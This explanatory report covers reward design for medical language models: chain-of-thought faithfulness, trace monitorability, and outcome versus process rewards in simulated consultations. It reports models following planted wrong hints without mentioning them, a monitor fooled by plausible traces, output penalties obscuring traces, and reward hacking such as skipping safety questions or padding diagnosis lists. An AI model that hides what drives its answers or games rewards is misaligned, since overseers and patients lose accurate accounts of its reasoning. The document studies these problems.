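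Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested three commercial models on 100 MedQA questions. In one experiment they removed the reasoning steps from the prompt one at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. This may mean that the models did not rely on the steps, but exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so losing one may not change the answer.

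Their hint experiment is easier to interpret. They added a line to the question stating that a particular wrong option was correct.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

Models that were usually right without the hint must have changed many of their answers because of it, and two of the three hardly ever mentioned the hint. A program counted the mentions by looking for explicit references, so it may have missed subtle ones. Another irrelevant cue, example questions whose correct answer was always in position B, almost never led the models to pick B wrongly. In the clinic, a hint might be a line in the woman's message saying that amoxicillin worked for her sister. If the model then prescribes amoxicillin and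 writes only about likely bacteria, the doctor won't know that this line influenced the choice.

General tests give similar results. The Brazilian magazine article *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026) describes an April 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, 2025) disputes how to read such numbers, because a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. The hint test therefore probably overstates unfaithfulness, though a doctor who needs to know about the sister would still want the trace to mention her.

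Reading the trace can make oversight worse. Exame also reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed logs of GPT-6 Astra's actions for violations. It missed 19% of the logs that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full trace. Nobody has published the number of logs or explained the difference, and in other experiments reading the trace helped. The trace may have given the reviewing model a plausible excuse for each action, and a busy doctor could be persuaded in the same way.

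### Which of the two a clinician needs

The quality of a reasoning trace and its faithfulness to the model's internal computation can vary independently. Agha, Jalil and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the protocol for a scale called REACT-AI. They state that the scale measures the quality of the clinical reasoning a model writes out, not its faithfulness. Raters give 1 to 3 points for each of 13 skills in four areas: gathering data, interpreting it, managing the patient, and reflecting on uncertainty and bias. The study will compare six models, with and without extended thinking, against medical students and five expert clinicians. When Agha and colleagues submitted the protocol in June 2026, they had not yet scored any responses, and they expect results in winter 2027.

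The five experts must not have seen the scale. Agha and colleagues reason that a clinician who knew it rewarded statements of uncertainty would make more of them and score higher without reasoning any better. A model trained against the same scale would be in the same position, with many thousands of attempts to learn which phrases earn points. The protocol proposes REACT-AI for evaluation, where this problem is much smaller.

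For a single prescription, a doctor mainly needs a sound rationale. Suppose the model writes that the woman isn't pregnant, has no allergies, fever or kidney disease, and can therefore take nitrofurantoin. The doctor can check those four facts against the conversation. If they are there, the prescription is justified, even if the model would have prescribed the drug regardless. The doctor doesn't need to know what happened inside the model, just as she can accept a colleague's good argument without knowing what prompted it.

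She needs the rationale to be faithful once she uses it as a reason to stop checking. After reading 50 sensible rationales that mention pregnancy, she may conclude that the model takes pregnancy into account, and sign the next prescription unread. But well-written rationales don't establish what determines the model's behaviour. The developer, the hospital's auditors and anyone investigating an accident need the same information, though perhaps not all of it. *Monitoring monitorability* argues that for most practical purposes an overseer only needs to be able to detect the particular behaviour of concern, which for this clinic could be prescribing without information about whether the patient is pregnant.

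Doctors are likely to use rationales in both ways, largely because they want to save time. Scoring traces for quality may therefore improve the text doctors read while making it weaker evidence. Testing faithfulness before and after training can show whether this has happened.

### Scoring something else

Developers can try to get the benefits of process checks without scoring the trace by having the model write a separate explanation for the clinician after it has finished reasoning, and scoring only that. The explanation can be accurate, complete and readable, while the trace stays unscored for auditors. The drawback is that the explanation is written to please a grader, so it can be judged only for quality, and the clinician reads the less revealing of the two texts.

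The separation is also imperfect because the same model writes the trace and the final output. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments that penalised a model for using the word "detector" in its output, then checked whether the word also became rarer in the trace, which was not penalised. In its review, Redwood Research treats this spillover as an observed effect and thinks it could plausibly damage monitorability more than OpenAI's accidental grading did. Hiding traces from the doctors who rate replies would stop their ratings from directly putting pressure on the trace, but it would not prevent this spillover.

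Developers can also score actions, as the precedence rule does. Under that rule the reward depends only on the consultation log, whatever the trace contains. A model that skips the questions loses the reward whether or not it writes that it is skipping them, so it gains nothing by hiding the fact. This approach works well in the running example, but it leaves uncorrected any inference that never shows up in an action. The woman might mention a late period, and the model might wrongly dismiss it in its trace and prescribe. The model would still pass the rule, because she answered the question. Unless a check on the prescription catches the mistake, only someone who reads the trace will find it.

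The third option is to keep step verifiers out of training and use them to choose among answers, as Med-PRM mostly does, or to flag doubtful ones. The developer then gives up the chance to teach the model better reasoning, and has to generate and check extra answers every time. Selection has a milder version of the original problem. If a verifier picks the best-looking of 64 traces, the model is unchanged, but the doctor sees a trace chosen for its appearance, so an auditor should read a random sample as well. Developers can also easily put the verifier's scores back into training by accident. For example, Yun and colleagues used Med-PRM's scores to pick traces and then fine-tuned a new policy on them. Even pure auditing exerts some pressure, as Korbak and colleagues warn. If developers keep fixing the problems that traces reveal and retraining, the remaining problems will tend to be ones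 that the traces don't reveal.

Some researchers disagree that rewarding a trace must spoil it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a trace for how much information it carries about the model's own output, without using labels or a monitor that the model must satisfy. This improved monitorability in all three models they tested, whose traces earlier training had made less informative. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a related method, in which a second model reads the trace and predicts how the first will answer a slightly different question. If the woman's trace gives the fact that she is not pregnant as a reason for choosing nitrofurantoin, the second model should predict a different drug for a pregnant patient, and the developer can check whether the first model changes its answer.

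Rewards like these make it harder for a trace to earn credit just by looking sound, so the objection to scoring traces for soundness applies only partly to them. However, they don't teach the model medicine. A trace that reads "I give everyone with these symptoms nitrofurantoin and never ask about pregnancy" would predict response B perfectly and deserve a high score. The developer would still need to check the log or the prescription to stop the model from behaving that way.

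## Does rewarding outcomes alone teach a sound clinical procedure?

A developer who does not score the model's reasoning trace must still decide whether to score the questions it asks or only its prescription. Scoring only the prescription would be enough if it taught the model to ask for the information it needs, as supporters of outcome rewards expect. Researchers can test this directly in simulated consultations by counting the model's questions before and after training.

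### Good diagnoses, weaker steps

Current models name the final diagnosis much better than they handle the steps before it. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case's findings in stages, and medical students marked their replies against the manual's answer key. Compared with their accuracy in choosing diagnostic tests, the models scored 13 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis, 5 points higher on managing the patient, and 8 points lower on the differential diagnosis, which is the list of diseases that could explain the symptoms.

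Rao and colleagues also report that models often failed more than 80% of differential diagnosis questions. That figure exaggerates the weakness, because a list that leaves out one disease counts as a failure. The researchers also switched off optional reasoning settings, so some models may do better in ordinary use.

Four kidney specialists found a similar pattern when they scored four models on nine steps of nine difficult cases (Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*). Each specialist gave up to 2 points per step, so the maximum combined score appears to be 8. Models averaged 7.50 for summarising the patient and for revising the diagnosis after test results arrived, but only 6.56 for the first differential diagnosis and 6.58 for the treatment plan. The specialists often disagreed (their agreement was 0.36, where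 1 is perfect), so the exact gaps are uncertain.

In both studies the models received the findings at each stage whether or not they asked for them. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases in which they had to request the data one item at a time. The best model scored 68.1% overall. Models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, which held the genetic results that guide treatment. Yet reasoning traces from 17 of the models averaged 8.2 out of 10 on a clinical reasoning rubric, so a doctor could read a sensible argument without noticing that the model had never requested the decisive test.

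Models that obtained more of the information were more accurate (a correlation of 0.69), though better models may be better at both gathering information and answering correctly. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) found that asking more questions alone rarely helps. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 13 to 39 points when models had to question a patient instead of reading a complete record. Kimi-K2.5, the most accurate model in conversation, reached 42% accuracy while covering 14% of the record's fields, whereas HuatuoGPT covered 37% of the fields and reached 36% accuracy.

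These studies did not vary how the models were trained, so they can't tell whether outcome rewards cause the weakness.

### A clinic with a known best strategy

Murphy and Saenz used different rewards to train the same model, Google's 4-billion-parameter medical model MedGemma, on three simulated tasks. In the refill task, the model decides whether to renew a prescription. In the diagnostics task, it decides how urgently to treat chest or abdominal pain, and it can ask about 18 findings and take five possible actions. In the dosing task, it chooses no, reduced or full treatment with a blood thinner, weighing the risk of clots against the risk of bleeding.

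At each turn the model either asks about one finding or commits to an action. The simulator looks up the finding in the patient's hidden record and reports whether it is present. The reward at the end is:

reward = U − 0.03 × number of questions

U is the value of the chosen action for the patient's true condition, taken from a table the researchers wrote. In one high-risk case, emergency treatment after four questions earned 0.83, so U was 0.95. Admitting the same patient to hospital after one question earned 0.17.

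The researchers set every probability in the simulator, so they could calculate the best possible strategy exactly. This strategy is based on how each possible answer would change the best action, and it ends the questioning when no remaining question is worth 0.03. It uses 3.9 questions on average in the diagnostics task, compared with 2.5 for the untrained model. Outcome-only training uses the same reward that this strategy maximises, so a model that fully learned to maximise it would ask more questions than it did at the start.

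### Higher scores from fewer questions

With outcome-only training, the average reward on new patients in the diagnostics task rose from 0.251 to 0.285, but the number of questions fell from 2.5 to 1.8 and the reward on high-risk patients fell from 0.160 to 0.098.

Most of the 0.034 total gain came from asking fewer questions. Each question carried a penalty of 0.03, so asking roughly 0.7 fewer saved 0.020, or some 60% of the gain. Better choices of action added only 0.014.

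The decline on high-risk patients is much less certain than the fall in the number of questions, because only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk. Murphy and Saenz tried each case 12 times and measured support, the share of cases in which at least one attempt came within 0.03 of the best strategy's reward. The untrained model had support on one of the two high-risk cases (0.50). Outcome-only training averaged 0.33 over three runs, because one run lost support on that case. The paper's tables give this 0.33 figure, but one sentence in its text gives 0.038.

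The arithmetic of GRPO suggests one reason why training on a reward that favours asking would teach a model to ask less, though the researchers did not test it. In the imaginary clinic, five of the 100 women can't safely take the usual drug. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, always asking four questions earns a slightly higher average reward than never asking. Suppose that the model asks the questions in half of its rollouts for each woman and skips them in the other half.

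For each of the 95 women who can take the drug, the rollouts that ask get 0.96 and the silent ones get 1. The difference is small, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages become −1 for asking and +1 for silence. For each of the other five women, asking gets 0.96 and silence gets 0, so the advantages are reversed. The opening message is the same every time, so 95 groups push the model towards silence and five push it towards asking. Training therefore favours silence, even though its average reward is lower (0.95 against 0.96). A bigger penalty for harming a pregnant patient wouldn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

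A variant of GRPO that skips this division, like the one used to train Med-TIV, would preserve differences in how much is at stake, so the pushes would be 95 × 0.02 = 1.9 towards silence and 5 × 0.48 = 2.4 towards asking.

### Credit for reducing uncertainty

Murphy and Saenz tried to correct the decline by also rewarding questions whose answers make the patient's condition less uncertain. They measured uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where each p is the probability of one possible condition given what the model has learned so far. Entropy is 0 when one condition is certain, and its unit with natural logarithms is the nat. The credit for a question and the new training reward are:

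credit = H(before the answer) − H(after the answer)

training reward = U − 0.03 × number of questions + λ × sum of credits

λ sets how much the credit counts. The design is adapted from potential-based shaping, an older method of adding intermediate rewards. The researchers used it only in training and scored every model on the original reward.

Suppose the only uncertainty about the woman with burning urination is whether she is pregnant, with a probability of 5%. The entropy before the question is −0.05 ln 0.05 − 0.95 ln 0.95, or about 0.20 nats. Her answer reduces it to 0, so the credit is 0.20. If λ is 0.2, asking adds 0.04 to the reward, more than the 0.03 penalty for the question. If λ is 0.1, it adds only 0.02, so asking still lowers the model's total reward.

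The credit depends on how uncertain a fact is, not on how much it matters. If the infection were equally likely to come from either of two bacteria that the same drug kills, a test to tell them apart would earn 0.69 nats, over three times as much as the question about pregnancy. Murphy and Saenz recognise this problem and suggest instead rewarding a question for the chance that its answer changes the best action.

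The credit also doesn't identify which question was useful. The uncertainty after one answer is the uncertainty before the next question, so the credits add up to the starting uncertainty minus the final uncertainty. GRPO then applies that total to the whole rollout, as with any other reward.

Even so, the credit helped in the diagnostics task. The table also includes a method that trains the model to gather information in one phase and choose an action in another, with a separate reward for each.

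| Training | Average reward | Reward, high-risk patients | Support, moderate-risk patients | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| Outcome reward plus credit (λ = 0.2) | 0.313 | 0.157 | 0.67 | 2.1 |
| Separate phases | 0.304 | 0.158 | 0.74 | 5.0 |

The result for moderate-risk patients is the most convincing, because there were 35 of them and the improvement over outcome-only training held on average across three training runs. Better choices of action account for about 0.05 of the 0.062 gain in average reward. But on high-risk patients, the credit only brought the model back to where it had started, and the model asked these patients between 1.1 and 1.5 questions on average. The average rewards with and without the credit also overlap across runs.

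Support is a generous measure of how well a model would do in a patient's single consultation. A model that handles a case well in one attempt out of five would have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts.

Training in separate phases produced the best choices of action, worth about 0.13 more than the untrained model's, but the extra questions offset more than half of that gain. On low-risk patients, where the best strategy stops early, support fell from 0.48 to 0.04. An earlier version of this model reached 0.248 on high-risk patients, but the researchers had chosen that version based on its test results, and the advantage had disappeared by the end of training.

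### How much credit to give

In the dosing task, the result is sensitive to λ. A useful question reduces entropy by about 0.33 nats, so its credit covers the 0.03 charge for asking it once λ reaches about 0.09. The best strategy asks about 2.8 questions on average. The last column of the table adds the charges back to show the average value of the doses chosen.

| Training | Average reward | Questions | Consultations with one question | Value of doses chosen |
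|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.022 | 2.76 | 74% | 0.061 |
| Outcome reward only | −0.012 | 1.40 | 91% | 0.030 |
| λ = 0.03 | −0.010 | 1.24 | 93% | 0.027 |
| λ = 0.1 | −0.036 | 2.67 | 62% | 0.044 |
| λ = 0.2 | −0.091 | 4.10 | 31% | 0.032 |

The model asked too few questions with λ at 0.03 and too many at 0.2. Murphy and Saenz describe 0.1 as the best calibrated setting because the average number of questions is close to that of the best strategy. But 62% of consultations at that setting still had only one question. If both figures cover the same consultations, the rest averaged about 5.4 questions, so the average combines consultations with too few questions and consultations with too many.

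Every version of training also made the choice of dose worse. Outcome-only training raised the average reward solely by reducing the number of questions the model asked. It also raised the reward for patients with a high risk of clots, from 0.396 to 0.627, but the researchers attribute this to a habit of treating aggressively on little information. A full dose suits a patient who is likely to have a clot, even if the model never found out that she was. Asking questions can improve the reward only slightly in the dosing task, since the best strategy beats the best fixed dose by only 0.075, compared with 0.161 in the diagnostics task.

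In the refill task, the credit delayed the decline but did not prevent it. After fine-tuning on example consultations, the model asked 2.8 questions and earned a reward of 0.195 on high-risk patients. Outcome-only training then cut these figures to 1.3 and 0.032, and training with the credit cut them to 1.6 and 0.043. Both final rewards were below the 0.151 the model earned before any training, even though the average reward over all patients rose from 0.318 after fine-tuning to more than 0.41 in both cases. Early in training, the high-risk reward was 0.205 with the credit and −0.007 without it.

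A last experiment tested whether reinforcement learning can restore a skill that the example consultations mostly lacked. The researchers removed 70% of the high-risk examples from the diagnostics training data. The resulting model's average reward was 0.337 overall but −0.285 on the 14 high-risk patients in a larger test, although at least one of its 12 attempts on each of them was close to the best strategy (a support of 1.00). Training with the credit raised the high-risk reward to 0.092, but support on those patients fell to 0.14 and the overall average to 0.236. When the researchers removed all the high-risk examples, the model never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning would have had no such choices to strengthen.

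These experiments support a narrow conclusion about how training can go wrong. The simulated patients always answer truthfully with a yes or a no, and no clinician has checked the values the researchers assigned to each action. The model is small, and each run had only 60 updates. The researchers repeated only the main diagnostics comparison with different random seeds, and the refill result is based on seven high-risk patients. They plan to repeat the work with a 27-billion-parameter model and have a clinician review the consultations.

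### When outcome training leads to more questions

Another experiment with outcome rewards had the opposite result. *PCQC* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 14,256 simulated consultations built from medical exam questions. The model starts with part of the case, questions a simulated patient and then picks an answer from a list. GRPO with a reward for the final answer raised average accuracy on four tests from 49.5% to 58.7% and the average number of questions from 1.46 to 2.25.

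The set-ups differ in ways that probably matter. Li and colleagues describe a reward that depends on the final answer and has no penalty for questions, so a rollout that asks nothing gets no more reward than one that asks and is right. Exam cases also tend to depend on a few specific facts. When those facts are hidden, asking a question helps in many cases, not just in one patient out of 20 or 30.

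Li and colleagues, however, got higher accuracy with fewer questions by giving each question its own credit. At a given point in the consultation, the model proposes four possible questions. The simulated patient answers all of them from the full record, but the consultation continues with only one. A separate language model, which does not change during training, then estimates the probability of the correct diagnosis after each answer. The method standardises the four estimates as GRPO does with rewards. If they are 0.30, 0.31, 0.34 and 0.65, the question with 0.65 gets a credit of about +1.5 and the others get between −0.4 and −0.6. Each credit applies only to the words of its own question, so the training signal does identify which question was useful.

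Combining the credit with the outcome reward raised average accuracy to 63.1% and cut the average number of questions to 1.51, a third fewer than with GRPO alone. Accuracy rose by 6.3 points on MedQA, which the researchers also used to choose which version of the model to keep, but by only 0.2 points on one of the other three sets.

This credit can undervalue questions that matter for prescribing. When the woman with burning urination says she isn't pregnant, the probability of a bladder infection hardly changes. Asking about pregnancy would therefore earn little credit, although it is one of the most important questions to ask before choosing the drug. A developer would need to score how well the answers support the right prescription instead.

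### Rewarding the search for evidence

Miao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *C-MIG*, applied a similar idea to models that search medical texts instead of questioning a patient. Their model can search up to three times, summarises what it finds after each search, and then names a diagnosis. The gain from a piece of information is:

gain = log-probability of the correct diagnosis with the information − log-probability without it

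A frozen copy of the base model computes the probability of the diagnosis without and with the summary. If a summary raises the probability of a one-word diagnosis from 0.2 to 0.4, its gain is ln 2, or about 0.69. A summary is rewarded only if its gain is in the upper half of the batch's positive gains. The reward for searching depends on improvement from one search to the next, and is zero if the first search did not help. Without this condition, the model could make a poor first search so that the next one looked better.

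Outcome rewards alone greatly improved the models' scores. On four diagnostic tests, an untrained 3-billion-parameter model averaged 0.8 out of 100. It averaged 19.6 after training with Search-R1, which rewards only the final answer, and 24.7 after training with C-MIG. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 2.0, 23.3 and 27.1. Most of the improvement was on the kind of case used in training. On the three unfamiliar tests, the smaller model averaged 7.5 with Search-R1 and 13.0 with C-MIG. On one of them, MedQA, the larger model did no better with C-MIG (15.7) than with Search-R1 (15.9).

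The results also depended on how the researchers measured a useful step. A model rewarded whenever a document it retrieved named the correct disease found such documents about as often as C-MIG did (51.5% of cases against 50.8%), but its diagnoses were right less often (51.8% against 55.8%). When the model being trained supplied the probabilities, the average fell from 24.7 to 21.3, probably because the standard for a useful step kept shifting. Miao and colleagues warn that an unchanging model can pass on its medical blind spots, and no clinician reviewed the diagnoses.

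An outcome check can also encourage shortcuts when the answer is a list. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 959 pathology cases. The model first lists possible diseases and requests laboratory tests, then gives a diagnosis after seeing the results. When any list containing the correct disease earned a reward of 1, the first list averaged 9.6 diseases. Models also added rare diseases to every case to collect reward, and used vague names that matched many conditions.

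Their own reward falls as the correct disease moves down the list and as the list gets longer. If the correct disease has rank i, the reward is:

reward = e^(−i/τ) ÷ (sum of e^(−j/τ) over all ranks j on the list)

When τ is 1.5, a single correct diagnosis scores 1. On a list of three, the correct disease scores 0.56 in first place and 0.29 in second. The researchers set τ to 0.8 for cases without test results and to 1.5 once results were available. The lower value penalises extra diseases less when the correct one comes first. The reward also adds 0.1 for requesting tests that can tell the listed diseases apart and subtracts 0.3 for the tricks described above.

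The first list was shorter than with the simple reward, at 7.4 diseases, and contained the correct one slightly more often (64.8% against 62.4%). The final diagnosis was right in 38.2% of cases, up from 31.4% but still well below the 48.2% of the larger QwQ-32B. The two rewards differed only in how they treated the list, so the comparison doesn't show how much the bonus for sensible tests contributed. A program simulated most of the test results using the true diagnosis, which may make them more helpful than real results.

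### Whether the written reasoning does any work

Outcome rewards could teach a model to collect the right facts and still leave its written reasoning disconnected from its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* tested this with two measures. Causal importance measures how much the answer depends on the trace. The researchers cut the trace off after each token, make the model answer at once, and compare the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full trace:

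causal importance = average over all cut-off points k of JS(p_k, p_T)

Here p_k is the probability after k tokens, p_T is the probability after the whole trace, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two differ and is 0 when they are equal. If the model would choose nitrofurantoin before writing anything, and nothing it writes changes that, causal importance is 0.

Sufficiency measures whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and ask another language model to work it out, once with the original question and once without. The trace scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. A trace that reads "burning urination, no fever, not pregnant, healthy kidneys, so a first-choice drug for a bladder infection" would probably pass. "Choose the usual antibiotic" would probably fail, because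 without the question the model can't tell what the drug is for. The test is lenient because a trace can pass with steps missing.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle, such as rotating a grid of numbers. Causal importance fell in 19 of them and sufficiency in 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well, so the trace added little. Where at least one measure stayed high, the model trained with reasoning scored about 18 points higher than the one trained without it.

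Two changes to training improved both measures. The first was to fine-tune the model on a few good traces before reinforcement learning. In eight puzzles where both measures had been close to zero, 64 example traces raised causal importance to about 0.4 and sufficiency to about 0.65 by the end of training, and accuracy rose too. The second was to add one of the measures to the outcome reward, which improved both measures without reducing accuracy. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also used a stricter version of that measure that removes such copies, and the improvement remained.

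The first remedy may not work in medicine, which is very different from puzzles. HuatuoGPT-o1 also learned from example traces before its reinforcement learning, yet it usually gave the same answer when researchers changed details about the patient. Neither measure checks whether the reasoning is medically sound. A trace could assume the woman isn't pregnant and still fully determine the answer and make it obvious to any reader.

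### Where outcome rewards are enough

Outcome rewards can teach sound procedure when skipping a step usually leads to a bad result. That was probably the case in the exam consultations, where GRPO taught the model to ask more questions, but it isn't in the bladder infection clinic. There, with any penalty for asking questions, the model gets a higher reward by asking none for most of the patients it trains on.

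The developer can change this without scoring the questions. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, training pushes the model towards asking more often than towards silence only when more than half of the training patients have a condition that rules out the usual drug. Without the division, and with a penalty of 0.01 per question, slightly more than 4% of patients would be enough. Removing the penalty would also work, but then nothing would stop the model from asking every patient about everything.

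Training can also reinforce asking only if the model already asks in some rollouts. Murphy and Saenz suggest two checks before training. The first compares the best fixed action with the best strategy that asks questions, to see whether asking helps. The second samples the model several times on each case to see whether it ever behaves well. Failing either check is a good reason not to start, but passing both doesn't guarantee that training will work. The diagnostics task passed both, and the model still learned to ask less. After training, the developer therefore needs to count the model's questions and report results for pregnant and feverish patients separately, since the average over all patients can rise while the results for these groups get worse.

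## Ways of combining reasoning checks with outcome checks

An outcome reward can fail to encourage a model to question its patients, and a process reward alone reinforces asking every question even when the model then picks the wrong drug. To avoid both problems, developers usually use both rewards. How they combine the two scores into one matters because GRPO compares only the total scores within a group.

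### Four rules applied to the same four responses

Let O be 1 if the drug suits the woman with burning urination and 0 if it doesn't. Let P be 1 if the model asked its four questions before prescribing and 0 otherwise. Response A then scores 1 on both, B only on O, C only on P, and D on neither. A developer could combine the scores by any of these rules:

- sum: 0.5 × O + 0.5 × P
- multiplier: O × (1 + P)
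- gate: 1.5 × O + g × P, where g is 1 if the drug is right and 0.25 if it is wrong
- veto: O × P

The table gives each response's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 (+1.41) | 0.5 (0) | 0.5 (0) | 0 (−1.41) |
| Multiplier | 2 (+1.51) | 1 (+0.30) | 0 (−0.90) | 0 (−0.90) |
| Gate | 2.5 (+1.43) | 1.5 (+0.43) | 0.25 (−0.81) | 0 (−1.06) |
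| Veto | 1 (+1.73) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) |

Every rule ranks A first, but the multiplier and the gate also give B a positive advantage, so training with either one makes blind prescribing more likely. The push toward B is a fifth as strong as the push toward A under the multiplier, and nearly a third as strong under the gate. Only the veto lowers the probability of B.

The sum gives B the group's average reward only because its weights are equal. With a weight of a on the outcome and b on the process, B's reward differs from the group average by (a − b) ÷ 2 and C's by (b − a) ÷ 2. Unequal weights therefore reinforce either the blind prescription (if a > b) or the wrong drug (if b > a).

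These results also depend on the other rollouts in the group. Suppose the model has learned to pick nitrofurantoin every time, and a group contains one A and three Bs. Only P varies, so all four rules give A an advantage of +1.73 and each B −0.58. The multiplier and the gate reinforce B only while other rollouts still choose the wrong drug. That stage may be short for a bladder infection, but it could last throughout training for a patient with six conditions and ten medicines.

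### Groups in which no rollout gets both right

The veto has the opposite weakness. If no rollout resembles A, every reward is 0 and GRPO learns nothing from the group.

| Group | Sum | Multiplier | Gate | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Bs and two Cs | No signal | Reinforces B | Reinforces B | No signal |
| Two Bs and two Ds | Reinforces B | Reinforces B | Reinforces B | No signal |
| Two Cs and two Ds | Reinforces C | No signal | Reinforces C | No signal |

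If the model behaves like A in 1% of its rollouts, about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one such rollout. If it does so in 10% of its rollouts, about 57% of groups do. A developer who applies a veto from the start to a model that rarely asks questions will waste most of the computation.

The first row is the worrying one for the multiplier and the gate. Only the two Cs contain questions, and both rules push the model away from them because they also chose the wrong drug. A model that is bad at choosing drugs could therefore learn to stop asking questions before it can learn that asking helps.

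A gate is useful in the last row, where all four prescriptions are wrong but C still gets 0.25 for its questions. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns that small difference into advantages of +1 and −1. The size of the partial credit doesn't matter in such a group, as long as it is above zero.

A veto is also the rule most sensitive to a faulty verifier. Suppose P is 1 only if a response passes five checks, and each check wrongly fails a sound response 3% of the time. About 14% of sound responses would get no reward, whereas summing the five scores would lower their reward by a few hundredths on average. A veto therefore suits a check that rarely errs, such as a program that applies the precedence rule to the consultation log.

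### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A model rewarded for its reasoning steps might learn to earn those rewards in ways that harm the patient. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which added rewards avoid this risk. Their result covers any task in which an agent moves from one state to another. In one of their examples, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal was rewarded for getting closer and not penalized for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

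The safe kind of reward, called potential-based shaping, starts with a potential Φ, a number that measures how promising each state is. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is:

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count as much as early ones. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F never changes which policies are best. They also proved that any added reward that can't be written this way makes an inferior policy look best in some task.

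Suppose Φ rises by 0.25 for each of the four facts the model establishes about the woman, so each answer she gives earns the model 0.25. When the consultation ends, Φ returns to 0 and the model loses everything it has gained. Response A gains 4 × 0.25 and then loses 1, so its total is 0, the same as B's. In general, when γ is 1, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving minus the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every rollout that begins with the same message.

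This kind of shaping has no effect with ordinary GRPO, which uses only the total reward, so A and B are still tied. Shaping helps algorithms that learn from each step's immediate reward, because the model gets the 0.25 as soon as it asks the question rather than after the final result.

The guarantee that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged is also less useful here. In the imaginary clinic where each question carries a penalty of 0.05, the outcome reward favours a model that never asks questions, and shaping would not change that. Shaping suits a developer who trusts the outcome reward but finds that models learn slowly from it. A developer who adds a process check because the outcome reward rewards the wrong behaviour needs a method that changes the best policy.

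Most process rewards change which policy is optimal, because the model keeps them at the end. This is true of P in all four rules above. Murphy and Saenz's credit for reducing uncertainty comes closer to leaving the optimal policy unchanged, since it adds up differences between states, but a model that finishes with less uncertainty still keeps more reward.

The change can reduce accuracy. For example, one policy might never ask and be right 90% of the time, while another always asks and is right 70% of the time.

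| Rule | Never asks, 90% right | Always asks, 70% right |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Sum | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Multiplier | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| Gate | 1.35 | 1.83 |
| Veto | 0 | 0.70 |

All four combinations rank the less accurate policy higher. Whether that ranking is right depends on how much harm each policy's mistakes do, which none of these scores measures.

### Adding a score for the written reasoning

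In practice, the most common way to combine the two checks is to add their scores. *MedCEG* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) does this to reward a model for covering the chain of evidence behind an answer. The researchers collected about 10,000 hard questions from exams and case reports, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rationale for each that reached the right answer. Three other models split every rationale into triplets, such as "bladder infection, calls for, nitrofurantoin", and the researchers kept a triplet if at least two of the models extracted it. They then worked backwards from the answer, kept only the triplets that led to it, and removed any shortcut that a longer chain already covered. The remaining triplets form the critical evidence graph.

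During training, another language model turns the policy's own trace into triplets, and a program compares them with the graph. The process score is a weighted sum of three parts:

process score = λ₁ × node coverage + λ₂ × structural correctness + λ₃ × chain completeness

Node coverage measures how closely the concepts in the trace match those in the graph. Structural correctness is the share of the graph's triplets that the trace contains. Chain completeness is the share that lies in the largest connected piece formed by the triplets the trace got right. The total reward adds simple scores for a correct answer and the right format.

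Suppose the woman's graph has four triplets: burning urination suggests a bladder infection, a bladder infection calls for nitrofurantoin, not being pregnant permits nitrofurantoin, and healthy kidneys also permit it. A trace with the first two triplets scores 0.5 for structure, and it also scores 0.5 for the chain because both triplets include the bladder infection. A trace with the first and third scores 0.5 for structure but only 0.25 for the chain, because nothing connects the symptom to the drug.

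All three parts measure what the trace includes, and none penalizes false additions. This matters little in an exam question, which states the patient's details. In a consultation, however, response B could make up the claims that the woman isn't pregnant and has healthy kidneys and still get full marks.

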